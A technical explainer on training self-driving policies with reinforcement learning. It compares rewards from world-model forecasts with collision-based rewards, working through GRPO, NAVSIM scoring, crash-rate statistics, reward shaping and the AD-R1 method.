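# Rewards from imagined outcomes and rewards from collisions in training self-driving policies

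## Reinforcement learning for driving, world models and the scores used to judge them

A driving policy is the part of a self-driving car that decides where the car goes next. In current research it is often a single neural network. The network takes in camera images, a navigation command such as "turn left", and the car's speed and recent motion. It outputs a trajectory, which is a planned path given as positions and headings over the next few seconds. A separate controller turns the path into steering and braking.

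Researchers usually train a driving policy in two stages. The policy first learns to copy recorded human driving, then improves through reinforcement learning, which uses a numerical reward to mark some trajectories as better than others. The reward can be based on actual collisions, but these are rare. It can also be based on the forecasts of a learned world model, which predicts what would happen if the car took a given path. A formula then converts the forecast into a reward. The model can produce a forecast for every path, including paths that no sensible driver would take, but the forecast can be wrong.

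### Copying safe drivers

The copying stage is imitation learning. Given $N$ recorded pairs of an observation $o_i$ and the path $y_i$ that the human driver then took, training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}\big(y_i,\ \pi_\theta(o_i)\big),$$

where $\pi_\theta(o_i)$ is the policy's own path for that observation and $\mathcal{L}$ measures how far it lies from the driver's. Nothing in this expression refers to safety or comfort. Two paths can lie equally far from the human one while only one of them brakes hard for no reason.

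Small errors also compound. In *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, a survey of how researchers refine such policies, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) give the example of a car that drifts slightly off the centre of its lane. The policy now faces a view that was rare in its training data, so its next decision is a little worse, and the drift can grow until the car leaves the road. The recordings do little to correct this. They consist mainly of professional drivers' trajectories in safe conditions, as Yan, Tang and colleagues note in *AD-R1* (2025). Drivers who never stray towards the kerb don't show how to recover from it, and no recording connects a bad steering decision with the crash it would have caused.

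### Scoring trajectories

In reinforcement learning, the policy samples several trajectories for a given scene, a reward function scores each, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable, so a scene need not have one correct path. Most methods add a penalty for moving too far from a reference policy, usually the imitation-trained one, so that the network keeps the skills it already has. Training can only use the trajectories the policy samples, so it cannot teach the policy to change lanes if none of them includes a lane change.

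Many driving systems use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced for training language models on mathematics. Older methods train a second network to estimate how much reward to expect in each situation. GRPO instead samples a group of $G$ outputs for the same input and compares them with each other. If the rewards are $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of output $i$ is

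$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

Training raises the probability of outputs with a positive advantage and lowers it for those with a negative one. The method keeps each update small by limiting how much a change in an output's probability can improve the training objective.

Suppose the policy samples four trajectories at a junction that earn rewards of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0, and the last one hits another car. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is about 0.35, so the advantages are 0.85, 0.57, 0.28 and −1.70. Training strongly discourages the crash. It also reinforces the 0.7 trajectory, the worst of the safe ones, because the crash lowered the mean below 0.7.

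If all four trajectories earn 0.9, every numerator is zero and the policy learns nothing from that scene. Yang and colleagues describe this as common in driving, since imitation-trained policies propose paths close to the demonstrations and nearly all of these get full marks in routine scenes. They write that similar rewards make the advantages small, but because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, that is strictly true only of identical rewards. Rewards of 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89 give advantages of 1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41, so the best path is reinforced more strongly for a lead of 0.01 than the best path at the junction was for avoiding a crash. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a book on training language models, lists this amplification of small differences among the method's biases. If a reward contains small errors, GRPO can give them as much weight in training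 as real differences between paths.

### What a world model predicts

The idea of an agent that learns a compact model of its environment and plans inside it drew wide attention through work by David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber in 2018. Kong, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *3D and 4D World Modeling*, write the predictive version as

$$\mathcal{P}\big(\mathbf{x}^{-t:0},\ \mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{act}}\big) \rightarrow \mathcal{S}^{1:k}.$$

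The model's inputs are the observations $\mathbf{x}$ from the past $t$ steps up to now and a description $\mathcal{C}_{\mathrm{act}}$ of what the car is about to do, such as a candidate trajectory. Its output $\mathcal{S}$ is the scene at each of the next $k$ steps. A rollout is one such future, run forward from a starting scene, or a run in an ordinary simulator. The action input makes the model useful for scoring, since two candidate trajectories from the same starting scene should lead to different futures. A program that only generates plausible street scenes is not a world model under Kong and colleagues' definition.

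World models for driving represent the predicted scene in different ways, and the representation affects how easy it is to compute a reward.

A 4D occupancy model divides the space around the car into small cubes, called voxels, and predicts which voxels will be full at each future moment. The fourth dimension is time. Many versions also predict what fills each voxel, such as road, a vehicle, a pedestrian or a building. Because the geometry is explicit, a collision can be detected by checking whether the car's own volume overlaps something solid. *OccWorld* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2023), an early example, trained a model to forecast both the scene and the car's own movement from past occupancy grids. The model predicted the motion of surrounding vehicles and the shape of the road ahead, but it failed to predict vehicles newly coming into view that did not appear in its input. *Driving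 in the Occupancy World* (2024) forecasts occupancy from camera images and uses the forecasts for planning.

Other models predict latent features, a compressed internal representation of the scene. This takes less computation than generating future scenes in pixels or voxels. However, latent features do not directly show where the nearest pedestrian is, so another trained component has to turn them into a reward.

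Video models generate the frames that the car's cameras would record. These frames have the same format as the policy's normal input, so the policy can replan from them repeatedly. Computing a reward still requires working out from the images where the objects are and whether the car touched them. A sharp picture can still show the wrong outcome. Yang and colleagues argue that what matters for training is whether the model preserves collisions, the reactions of other road users, progress along the route and rule violations, and that many world models operate at the level of pixels instead.

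### Programmed simulators and replayed recordings

A learned world model gets its dynamics from data, while people write the dynamics of a programmed simulator. *A Survey* (Long, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) covers both for robotics. It describes the simulator as an explicit model of the world outside the robot and the world model as an internal representation that the robot can plan with.

CARLA, the standard programmed simulator in driving research, renders artificial towns with a graphics engine. It runs in closed loop, meaning that the simulated world changes in response to the policy's actions and the policy then acts on new sensor images. Other traffic can react to the car, and the program directly registers a collision when two vehicles touch. Bench2Drive, a benchmark in CARLA, has 220 test routes over 44 kinds of interactive scenario, according to *SparseDriveV2* (2026). Its Success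 Rate measures how many routes a policy finishes in time without a traffic violation, and its Driving Score combines the distance completed with penalties for violations. CARLA's images and traffic differ from real ones, so a policy can do well there and worse on a real street. Its errors come from the programmers' simplifications, whereas a learned model is likely to err where it has little training data.

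*NAVSIM* (Dauner, Hallgarten and colleagues, 2024) presents a benchmark of the same name that avoids artificial images by replaying recorded drives. The policy sees real sensor data from one moment of a drive and proposes a four-second trajectory, with no further data to revise it. A simple motion model then simulates the car following that trajectory in a bird's-eye-view map of the scene. All other road users follow their recorded paths whatever the car does, so a van does not brake if the car cuts in front of it.

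Most recorded driving is too easy to reveal differences between policies. A baseline that holds speed and heading constant scored 79 out of 100 on the unfiltered data, so the benchmark excludes scenes in which this baseline scored above 80. It also excludes scenes in which the human driver scored below 80, often because of faulty labels. About 103,000 training samples and 12,000 test samples remain, and the test set is called navtest.

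### The NAVSIM scores

NAVSIM rates a trajectory with the Predictive Driver Model Score (PDMS):

$$\mathrm{PDMS} = \mathrm{NC}\times\mathrm{DAC}\times\frac{5\,\mathrm{EP}+5\,\mathrm{TTC}+2\,\mathrm{C}}{12}.$$

The thresholds below come from Dauner and colleagues' *Supplementary Material for NAVSIM* (2024).

| Subscore | What it checks | Values |
|---|---|---|
| NC, no at-fault collision | 0 for hitting a vehicle, cyclist or pedestrian; ½ for one static object such as a traffic cone | 0, ½, 1 |
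| DAC, drivable-area compliance | every corner of the car stays on drivable ground | 0, 1 |
| EP, ego progress | distance along the route, relative to what a rule-based planner with full knowledge of the scene could safely cover | 0 to 1 |
| TTC, time to collision | the car is never 0.9 seconds or less from hitting something at its current speed and heading | 0, 1 |
| C, comfort | acceleration and jerk stay within limits | 0, 1 |

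Suppose a car turns right, stays on the road, hits nothing, keeps its distance, drives smoothly and covers 80% of the reference progress. Its score is $1\times1\times(4+5+2)/12 = 0.917$, or 91.7 on the usual scale of 0 to 100. If the car comes within 0.9 seconds of hitting a cyclist, the TTC term drops to zero and the score drops to 50. If it hits the cyclist, the score is 0 regardless of progress.

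The evaluator applies the formula to each scene and then averages the results. Applying it to the averaged columns of a results table gives wrong totals, as *S2Planner* (2026) warns. For TransFuser, a common imitation-trained baseline, the averaged subscores give about 80, but the true PDMS is 84.0. A car that leaves the road tends to lose points on several subscores in the same scene, and multiplying the averages penalizes that scene more than once.

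The replay also affects which collisions count. When a policy slows down more than the human driver did, the recorded car behind may drive through the policy's car. NAVSIM therefore does not count rear-end hits on the policy's car as at-fault collisions, and so gives little weight to what happens behind it.

On navtest, the human drivers score 94.8, losing points almost entirely on progress, and the constant-velocity baseline scores 20.6. TransFuser fell short of the human score in 2024, but policies have since matched it. *FPD-Drive* (2026) reports 94.9 for its own policy and lists two others at 94.8. Differences of a few tenths at this level are hard to tell from noise, since TransFuser's score in the original paper ranged from 83.3 to 84.4 when it was trained from three random starting points.

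The second version of the benchmark uses an extended score, EPDMS, which adds multiplicative penalties for driving against the traffic direction and running red lights. It also adds lane keeping to the weighted average and replaces the single comfort check with two. In *Pseudo-Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, Cao, Hallgarten and colleagues (2025) also introduced a filter that removes the penalty for breaking a rule if the human driver broke the same rule in the same scene. This avoids penalising a policy for crossing the centre line to get round a parked lorry, but Cao and colleagues acknowledge that it can also excuse real mistakes.

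Their official test has two stages. The evaluator scores the policy's first trajectory, then scores the policy again from artificially rendered viewpoints near where that trajectory ended, giving the most weight to those closest to that endpoint. It then multiplies the results of the two stages. Other vehicles in this test react according to a simple car-following rule, while pedestrians still follow their recordings. Across 83 planners, the two-stage score correlated at 0.89 with results from a closed-loop simulator, compared with 0.83 for a single stage.

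Many papers nevertheless report EPDMS on navtest with one stage and replayed traffic, as *Beyond a Single Human Demonstration* (2026) does for one of its two sets of results. Cao and colleagues advise against this. An EPDMS score is hard to interpret without knowing which test produced it. Human drivers score 90.3 on single-stage navtest according to *SimWAM* (2026), while the best score on the two-stage test, which uses a harder set of scenes named navhard, was 56.6 as of March 2026.

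Researchers also use PDMS and EPDMS directly as rewards, so a policy may train on the same formula that is later used to evaluate it. It is unclear how far a high score carries over to interactive driving. In the results that Yang and colleagues collected, the policy EvaDrive has a PDMS of 94.9 and a Driving Score of 64.96 on Bench2Drive, while AutoVLA has 89.1 and 78.84. Two policies are weak evidence, and they differ in other ways (AutoVLA builds on a pretrained vision-language model and EvaDrive does not). Still, AutoVLA's closed-loop lead of almost 14 points is much larger than the tenths of a point that separate the leaders on navtest.

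## Why collisions teach slowly and what a denser reward adds

Cars seldom crash, so a reward that changes only when the car hits something is sparse, meaning it stays constant almost all the time. A dense reward differs between most trajectories, so training can rank most of the trajectories the policy samples. Imagined rewards, which are computed from a world model's forecast, are usually dense, and this is an argument for using them.

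### Crash rates

Human drivers in the United States travel about 800,000 km per police-reported crash, while one estimate for San Francisco is a crash every 24,800 km. *Building reliable sim driving agents by scaling self-play* (Cornelisse, Pandya and colleagues, 2025) cites both figures as a standard that policies trained by reinforcement learning were still far from reaching. The national figure has changed little since. *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024*, published in 2026 by NHTSA, the US road-safety agency, gives 6.18 million police-reported crashes over 3,294 billion miles, or one per 858,000 km.

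The two rates differ more than thirtyfold partly because they count different things. For the San Francisco estimate, two university institutes observed ridehail drivers over 5.6 million miles, mostly on slow city streets, between 2016 and 2018. The estimate includes minor bumps, according to *Human Ridehail Crash Rate Benchmark*, a summary by Cruise, the driverless-taxi company that supported the study. Crashes with a meaningful risk of injury happened once per 137,000 km. UMTRI's *Groundbreaking new approach to generating human-driver benchmarks* (2023) explains that national data cannot supply a comparable number because they omit unreported crashes and do not break down the distance driven by type of location. The national rate also counts a two-car crash once, although both cars contribute to the distance. The NSC, a US safety organisation, lists 10.9 million vehicles in the 2024 crashes,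 so an individual vehicle is in a crash about every 480,000 km.

A safer driver leaves even fewer crashes to learn from. Waymo, which runs taxis in several US cities, had covered 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. The company reports 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, or one per 2.4 million km, against an estimated 3.77 per million miles for human drivers in the same areas. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), an outside analysis, puts Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes 68% below the human rate, over about 50 million miles up to 2024.

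A four-second plan at 30 km/h covers about 33 metres. Dividing each distance by that length gives the average number of such plans a driver would complete per crash. The speed is unrealistically low for a national average that includes motorways, but using it throughout puts the rates on one scale.

| Drivers | Event | Distance per event | Four-second plans per event |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco ridehail | any crash, minor ones included | 24,800 km | 744,000 |
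| San Francisco ridehail | crash with meaningful injury risk | 137,000 km | 4.1 million |
| United States, 2024 | police-reported crash | 858,000 km | 26 million |
| Waymo, to June 2026 | crash with a reported injury | 2.4 million km | 72 million |

Even at the highest of these rates, a plan has about a 1.3 in a million chance of ending in a crash. If NAVSIM's 103,000 or so training samples were ordinary four-second stretches of San Francisco driving, they would contain 0.14 crashes on average. Recording more human driving is therefore a slow way to collect examples of what not to do. *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes safety-critical interactions as "vanishingly rare" in such recordings. Researchers get most of their collisions from simulators and replayed scenes instead, where a policy can try bad paths without hurting anyone.

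### Groups without a collision

A policy in training samples worse paths than a careful human would choose, so its plans collide far more often than once in 744,000. Suppose that 1.8% of them do. On NAVSIM this would mean an average no-collision subscore of 98.2, if every collision scored zero. Suppose also that the reward is 1 for a plan without a collision and 0 for a plan with one. GRPO can learn from a group of plans only if their rewards differ, so the group needs at least one collision and at least one safe plan. With a collision probability $q$ and $G$ independent samples, the chance of such a mixed group is

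$$1-(1-q)^G-q^G.$$

For $q = 0.018$, a group of 8 contains a collision 13.5% of the time. The policy learns nothing from the other 86.5% of groups, so the computation that produced them is wasted. A group of 64 contains a collision about 69% of the time but requires eight times as many samples.

| Share of plans that collide | Mixed groups, $G=8$ | Mixed groups, $G=64$ |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
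| 1.8% | 13.5% | 69% |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6.2% |
| 1.3 in a million | 0.001% | 0.009% |

The signal fades as the policy improves. Early in training, a policy crashes often enough to learn from nearly every large group, but one that collides in only one plan in a thousand learns nothing from 99% of its groups of 8. The last row shows how much signal would remain at the San Francisco crash rate.

These figures are optimistic because the samples in a group are not independent. They all start from one scene and come from one policy, which tends to produce similar plans. On an empty road all eight plans are safe, and if the policy fails to detect a stopped lorry, most of the eight may hit it. As an extreme case with the same overall collision rate, suppose each plan has a 90% chance of colliding in 2% of scenes and no chance in the rest. Only 1.1% of groups of 8 are then mixed, not 13.5%. Even with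 groups of 64 the share is only 2.0%, because extra samples never produce a collision in the safe scenes. In general, for a fixed average collision rate, a group is most likely to contain a collision when every scene is equally dangerous, which is far from true of real traffic.

Raising the penalty for crashes doesn't solve the problem, because it also raises the variance of the reward. *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua, 2016) works out the effect on a basic policy-gradient method, which weights each sampled sequence of actions by its reward. Ordinary sequences earn between −1 and 1, and an accident, which has probability $p$, earns $-r$. Accidents then change the average reward by only $-pr$. Unless $r$ is much larger than $1/p$, a policy can gain more from bold overtaking than it loses from the resulting accidents. But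 the variance of the reward grows with $pr^2$, which is then also much larger than $1/p$. At the San Francisco rate, $1/p$ is 744,000. Even a penalty of that size would give the reward a standard deviation of about 860, when its normal range is only 2 wide. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues took safety out of the learned part. Their policy learns which manoeuvres to aim for, and a programmed planner with hard constraints prevents collisions.

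GRPO rescales the rewards in every group, so if one plan collides and the rest get equal rewards, the colliding plan's advantage is $-\sqrt{G-1}$ whether the penalty is 1 or 1,000. If the safe plans' rewards differ, a large penalty shrinks the differences between their advantages. At the junction in the earlier example, safe trajectories with rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 had advantages of 0.85, 0.57 and 0.28 when the crash scored 0. If the crash had scored −1,000, all three advantages would have been about 0.58, and training would no longer have preferred the best trajectory.

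Collision rewards can still work if generating experience takes little computation. Cornelisse and colleagues trained agents with little more than a bonus for reaching a goal and fixed penalties for collisions and leaving the road, but this took on the order of a billion simulated steps. Their agents were small networks that received positions and speeds directly. Rowe and colleagues judge that the same kind of training would take far too much computation for a large network that has to process camera images at every step. The difficulty is also common in programmed simulators. *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving* (Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon, 2025) lists sparse rewards among the persistent problems in a literature of about 100 papers on CARLA, one such simulator.

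### Credit assignment

When a plan does end in a collision, training still has to work out which part of it was wrong. This is the credit assignment problem. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues start from the basic policy-gradient estimate. For a sequence of $T$ steps that earns a total reward $R$, it is

$$\hat g = R\,(g_1+g_2+\dots+g_T).$$

Here $g_t$ is the gradient of the log-probability of the action taken at step $t$, the direction to change the network's parameters to make that action more likely. The same $R$ multiplies every term. Suppose a car brakes correctly for a pedestrian at second three, makes a bad lane change at second seven and hits another car at second nine. A single penalty at the end makes both the braking and the lane change less likely.

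The estimate is correct when averaged over enough runs, because good braking also occurs in many runs that end well, and these outweigh the undeserved blame. But the variance of the estimate increases with the number of steps, so longer sequences need more runs. Subtracting a baseline, such as the typical reward, reduces the variance. It is also valid to replace the total reward at each step with the reward expected given everything that has happened so far, if that can be estimated. This expected reward drops at the bad lane change and not at the braking, so it puts the blame closer to the mistake.

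The problem remains when a policy outputs a whole path at once. GRPO gives a four-second trajectory a single advantage, which applies equally to its first half-second and its last. Comparing plans within a group helps somewhat because their advantages sum to zero. If a policy generates its path step by step and all eight plans begin identically, the updates to the shared beginning cancel. After the plans diverge, though, a collision counts against the whole rest of the path.

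Knowing the moment of impact rules out anything the car did after the crash, but it doesn't identify what caused it. A car that enters a bend too fast may touch the barrier two seconds later, when no steering input could have saved it. The early part of the path may also contain nothing to correct. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, point out that part of a crash trajectory may not be safety-critical until another road user does something dangerous, and that the moments before then may contain no useful information for training.

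### Graded outcomes

A collision flag also treats very different crashes alike. In Waymo's data, 41% of the crashes that didn't involve pedestrians, cyclists or motorcyclists changed the vehicles' speed by less than 1 mph, which usually means dents and scratches. In the San Francisco study, about four in five crashes fell below the threshold for a meaningful risk of injury. A policy trained to reduce the number of crashes would learn mostly from these minor ones. If the reward also depends on impact speed, or on whether the car hits a cone or a cyclist, the policy can learn to choose the less harmful of two bad plans. This matters most in scenes where every sampled plan collides, since a collision flag gives all of them the same reward.

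A reward can also grade safe plans by how much room they leave. Suppose four plans pass a cyclist with clearances of 0.3, 0.8, 1.0 and 1.4 metres. None of them hits the cyclist, so all four get the same collision reward and GRPO gets no training signal from them. If the reward is instead the clearance in metres, capped at 1, the advantages are −1.66, 0.09, 0.79 and 0.79. Training now discourages the narrow pass even though no plan caused a crash. The cap keeps the policy from swerving across the road for a little more clearance.

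Liu and Feng give a more general reason to include near misses. Training to lower the crash rate needs cases where the car avoided a crash as well as cases where it crashed, because comparing them shows which action made the difference.

The third kind of grading uses time. A plan that clips a parked car after 3.8 seconds has usually gone wrong later than one that hits it after 0.6 seconds, and a reward for each time step can reflect this. AD-R1, for example, computes its reward terms from a forecast of occupied space at several future moments.

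None of this requires a world model. A programmed simulator can measure clearance and impact speed exactly, and NAVSIM's time-to-collision check already penalizes near misses in replayed scenes. A world model can start from a real recorded scene and predict what would happen if the car took a path that nobody drove, including how other road users might respond. In NAVSIM's replay, the van never brakes when the policy cuts in. A world model might predict that it does, which could make the computed clearance or impact speed more accurate, or less accurate if the model has learned that vans always brake in time.

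### Noise at full size

A dense reward gives GRPO differences between trajectories to learn from, but those differences aren't necessarily informative. Adding a random number to each trajectory's reward, for example, would make the reward dense, and the policy would learn nothing useful from it. How informative the differences are depends on their size relative to the errors in the forecast.

Write the imagined reward of plan $i$ as $r_i=s_i+\varepsilon_i$, where $s_i$ is the score the plan deserves and $\varepsilon_i$ is the prediction error. If all the plans in a group deserve the same score, it cancels when GRPO subtracts the mean, and the advantage becomes

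$$\hat A_i=\frac{\varepsilon_i-\mathrm{mean}(\varepsilon)}{\mathrm{std}(\varepsilon)}.$$

The errors appear in both the numerator and the denominator, so their overall size cancels out. Rewards of 0.901, 0.900, 0.900 and 0.899 produce the same advantages as 0.91, 0.90, 0.90 and 0.89, so a world model ten times more accurate would not make these updates smaller.

When the plans do differ in quality, error accounts for a share $\sigma^2/(\sigma^2+\tau^2)$ of the variance in their rewards, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the errors and $\tau$ that of the deserved scores, assuming the two are unrelated. If $\sigma$ is 0.02 on a reward between 0 and 1, that share is less than half a percent in a dangerous scene where $\tau$ is 0.3, but 94% on a quiet road where $\tau$ is 0.005. GRPO still gives both scenes updates of about the same size, and quiet roads are far more common.

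With a collision reward, those quiet scenes would have produced no update, which is wasteful but does the policy no harm. A noisy dense reward still updates the policy in these scenes, so its errors can affect what the policy learns. Random errors point in different directions from scene to scene and largely average out, though they slow training. Errors that always favour the same behaviour add up. For example, if the model consistently underestimates how close the car comes to the kerb, thousands of routine scenes will each push the policy slightly towards the kerb.

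Subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation would leave a difference of 0.001 at 0.001. Noise on quiet roads would then have little effect, but so would real differences of the same size, such as that between a good path and a slightly better one. Rescaling cannot separate noise from real differences without an estimate of how accurate the forecast is.

### Potential-based shaping

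Adding rewards to speed up learning is an old technique called reward shaping, and it can produce unintended behavior. In 1998, Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm trained a simulated cyclist to ride to a goal and rewarded it for progress along the way. It learned to ride in circles, because it was rewarded for moving towards the goal but not penalized for moving away.

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, found the condition under which an added reward cannot cause this. Choose any function $\Phi$ that assigns a number, called a potential, to each state. When an action $a$ takes the car from state $s$ to state $s'$, add

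$$F(s,a,s')=\gamma\,\Phi(s')-\Phi(s)$$

to the original reward, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor, a number of at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Over an episode of $T$ steps, with $s_t$ and $a_t$ the state and action at step $t$, the additions form a sum in which all the intermediate terms cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t F(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})=\gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0).$$

If the potential is zero at the end of the episode, only $-\Phi(s_0)$ remains. This term depends only on where the car started, so it changes every policy's total reward by the same amount, and the best policy stays the same. For the cyclist, the potential could increase closer to the goal. Without discounting, riding away would then lose exactly the reward gained by riding closer, so riding in a full circle would add no reward overall.

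A driving reward can easily violate this condition. Suppose a car gets 1 point for arriving and a bonus of 0.01 for every second in which it stays at least two metres from other vehicles. Waiting in an empty side street for ten minutes earns 6 points, so the best policy is never to arrive. If clearance were the potential instead, the car would earn points for moving away from traffic, lose them for moving back, and gain nothing by waiting.

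The condition is also necessary when nothing more is known about the problem. Any other change to the reward, apart from multiplying all of it by a positive number, may then make a worse policy optimal. Ng and colleagues traced several well-known failures of reward shaping to additions that did not meet the condition. Some other additions happen to leave the best policy unchanged, but nobody can know this in advance from the reward alone.

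The theorem generally does not cover imagined rewards. It guarantees that the added terms preserve the optimal policy of the original reward, which is useful only if that reward is correct, and an imagined reward often replaces the true outcome. The usual scores are also not differences in potential. They grade a predicted path on collisions, clearance and progress, and later terms do not cancel the points the policy gains.

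Potential-based shaping has no effect when GRPO trains on single plans and the potential is zero at the end of the episode. If the policy chooses one four-second trajectory and the episode ends there, the shaping term adds $-\Phi(s_0)$ to every plan in the group, and GRPO subtracts it along with the mean. Any reward addition that changes the ranking of the plans can also change which one comes first, so it is safe only to the extent that the forecast behind it is right.

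There is more scope for a denser reward when training runs step by step over a long drive and still has a true collision reward. A world model's estimate of how safe each state is could then serve as the potential for reward shaping. Errors in that estimate might slow learning, but they would not change which policy is best. A policy trained for a limited time may still fall well short of that optimum.

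### Dense data

In research on driving, "dense" can also describe the training data. *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, published by Feng and colleagues in *Nature* in 2023, removes uneventful moments from the data so that a larger share of what remains is relevant to safety. It does not change the source of the reward.

Liu and Feng had set out the reasoning a year earlier under the name "curse of rarity". Let $X$ be the contribution of one training sample to the estimated gradient. Most samples come from normal driving, and their contributions average zero. A small share $\rho$ comes from critical events, which carry all the useful information. Setting the contributions of normal samples to zero therefore leaves the expected gradient $\mu$ unchanged while removing their noise. If normal and critical samples contribute equally large squared values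 on average, the variance per sample falls from $\sigma_1^2$ to

$$\sigma_2^2=\rho\,\mathbb{E}[X^2]-\mu^2\ \le\ \rho\,\sigma_1^2.$$

If one sample in a million is critical, the unfiltered estimate needs at least a million times as many samples for the same precision. This result assumes that critical and other samples produce gradients of equal size. Liu and Feng defend that assumption for the start of training, when a randomly initialised network produces gradients unrelated to danger. Their defence does not cover a policy that has already learned to imitate human drivers.

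Under GRPO, the choice of reward affects whether the assumption holds. With a pure collision reward, groups in quiet scenes contribute exactly zero, so filtering them out saves computation but doesn't reduce noise. A noisy dense reward gives those groups advantages as large as those in dangerous scenes. This resembles the situation in Liu and Feng's theorem, where the many normal samples contribute nothing on average but their noise obscures the few samples that matter. Dense rewards and dense data are therefore compatible, and a policy trained on imagined rewards may gain more from dropping routine scenes than one trained on collisions.

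The filter needs a definition of a critical event, which Liu and Feng regard as the hard part. Keeping only crashes is too narrow, they argue, because it excludes near misses. If the filter discards moments that matter, the gradient will be biased, and adding more data filtered the same way will not correct it.

Rarity also affects the world model. Liu and Feng note that dangerous behaviour by other road users may have a probability of around one in a million, so a small absolute error in predicting it could be fatal. Li, Jin and colleagues (2025) write in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Driving* that most work in the field has avoided explicit models of complex traffic because accurate dynamics are difficult to obtain. Ordinary recordings contain almost no collisions. A world model trained on them can score every plan the policy samples, but its scores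 for dangerous plans are based on the same few crashes that made the collision reward sparse.

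## AD-R1: a reward computed from predicted 4D occupancy

AD-R1 refines a driving policy that has already learned by imitation. It computes its imagined reward by applying a fixed formula to a world model's 4D occupancy forecast. Yan and colleagues at the University of Macau, the Chinese carmaker Li Auto and several other institutions published it in November 2025, and it later appeared in the Findings track of CVPR 2026, a computer vision conference. They trained the world model partly on synthetic collisions to correct its tendency to predict safe outcomes for unsafe plans.

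They describe the resulting feedback as dense. Their published formulas make it possible to check which plans actually receive different rewards.

### The training loop

Yan and colleagues refined two existing policies, DiffusionDrive and ReCogDrive. Both generate a path by diffusion, which starts from random noise and removes it over several steps until a usable path remains. Reinforcement learning needs to know how probable each sampled path was. Li, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *ReCogDrive*, treat each denoising step as a draw from a Gaussian distribution and add up the log-probabilities of the steps. AD-R1 adopts the same approach. For each training scene it works as follows:

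1. The policy samples a group of $G$ trajectories, 64 for DiffusionDrive and 8 for ReCogDrive.
2. The world model takes four occupancy grids covering the past two seconds, together with one of the trajectories. It predicts six grids, one for each half-second of the next three seconds, and repeats this for every trajectory in the group.
3. The reward function turns each set of six grids into a single number.
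4. GRPO compares these numbers within the group and updates the policy.

Each grid measures 200 × 200 × 16 voxels. A voxel is 0.4 metres on each side, so the grid covers 80 by 80 metres to a height of 6.4 metres.

With $\tau_i$ for the sampled trajectories, $o$ for the observation and $\hat A_i$ for the GRPO advantages, the loss is

$$-\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\hat A_i\,\log\pi_\theta(\tau_i\mid o)\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[-\log\pi_\theta(\tau\mid o)\big].$$

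The first part is the GRPO update. The second keeps the policy close to the original policy $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ by drawing paths from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ and penalizing the new policy for making them improbable, with $\lambda$ setting the strength of the penalty. This protects useful skills, but also any bad paths that the original policy tends to produce.

The policy plans once per scene and never receives the predicted grids as a new observation, so it cannot correct its plan during a rollout. The predicted outcome feeds back only into the training update, although Yan and colleagues call the method closed-loop.

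Refinement took about 24 hours on eight Nvidia H20 processors and made ten passes through the NAVSIM training set. With 64 plans for each of 103,000 scenes, ten passes would require 66 million rollouts, and Yan and colleagues limited the group sizes because of the computation involved. They also relied on human-checked 3D annotations to prepare the synthetic crashes. *DreamerAD* (2026), which describes a later system, lists both the computation and the need for annotations among the limitations of such methods.

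### The reward terms

The reward function looks up which voxels the car would occupy in each predicted grid and what else is there. For collisions it uses intersection over union (IoU), the number of voxels that two objects share divided by the number that at least one of them occupies. Let $V_{\mathrm{ego}}$ be the car's voxels at time $t$ and $V_k$ those of another road user $k$. Then

$$\mathrm{IoU}_{t,k}=\frac{|V_{\mathrm{ego}}\cap V_k|}{|V_{\mathrm{ego}}\cup V_k|},\qquad
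R_{\mathrm{coll}}=-\sum_{t,k}\Big[C_{\mathrm{base}}\,\mathbb{1}(\mathrm{IoU}_{t,k}>0)+C_{\mathrm{iou}}\,\mathrm{IoU}_{t,k}\Big].$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}$ equals 1 if the two objects share any voxel and 0 otherwise. Any contact therefore adds a fixed penalty $C_{\mathrm{base}}$, and a larger overlap increases the penalty. Yan and colleagues intend the overlap to approximate the severity of the impact. The total reward is a weighted sum of this term and five others.

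| Term | Formula | Published weight |
|---|---|---|
| Collision | $R_{\mathrm{coll}}$, as above | −20 |
| Off-road | $-\sum_t$ (number of voxels under the car labelled sidewalk or vegetation) | −10 |
| Vertical clearance | $-\sum_t$ (number of building voxels in a safety zone above the car) | −15 |
| Surface stability | $-\sum_t \mathrm{Var}(Z)$, where $Z$ is the height of the road voxels under the car | −2 |
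| Progress | distance travelled along the route | +1 |
| Speed | closeness to a target speed, usually the speed limit | +0.5 |

The printed reward has a sign error. The formulas for the four penalties already begin with a minus sign, and their weights are also negative, so multiplying them would reward the policy for crashing. The weights have to be read as magnitudes, so that a collision lowers the reward by 20 times the bracketed amount.

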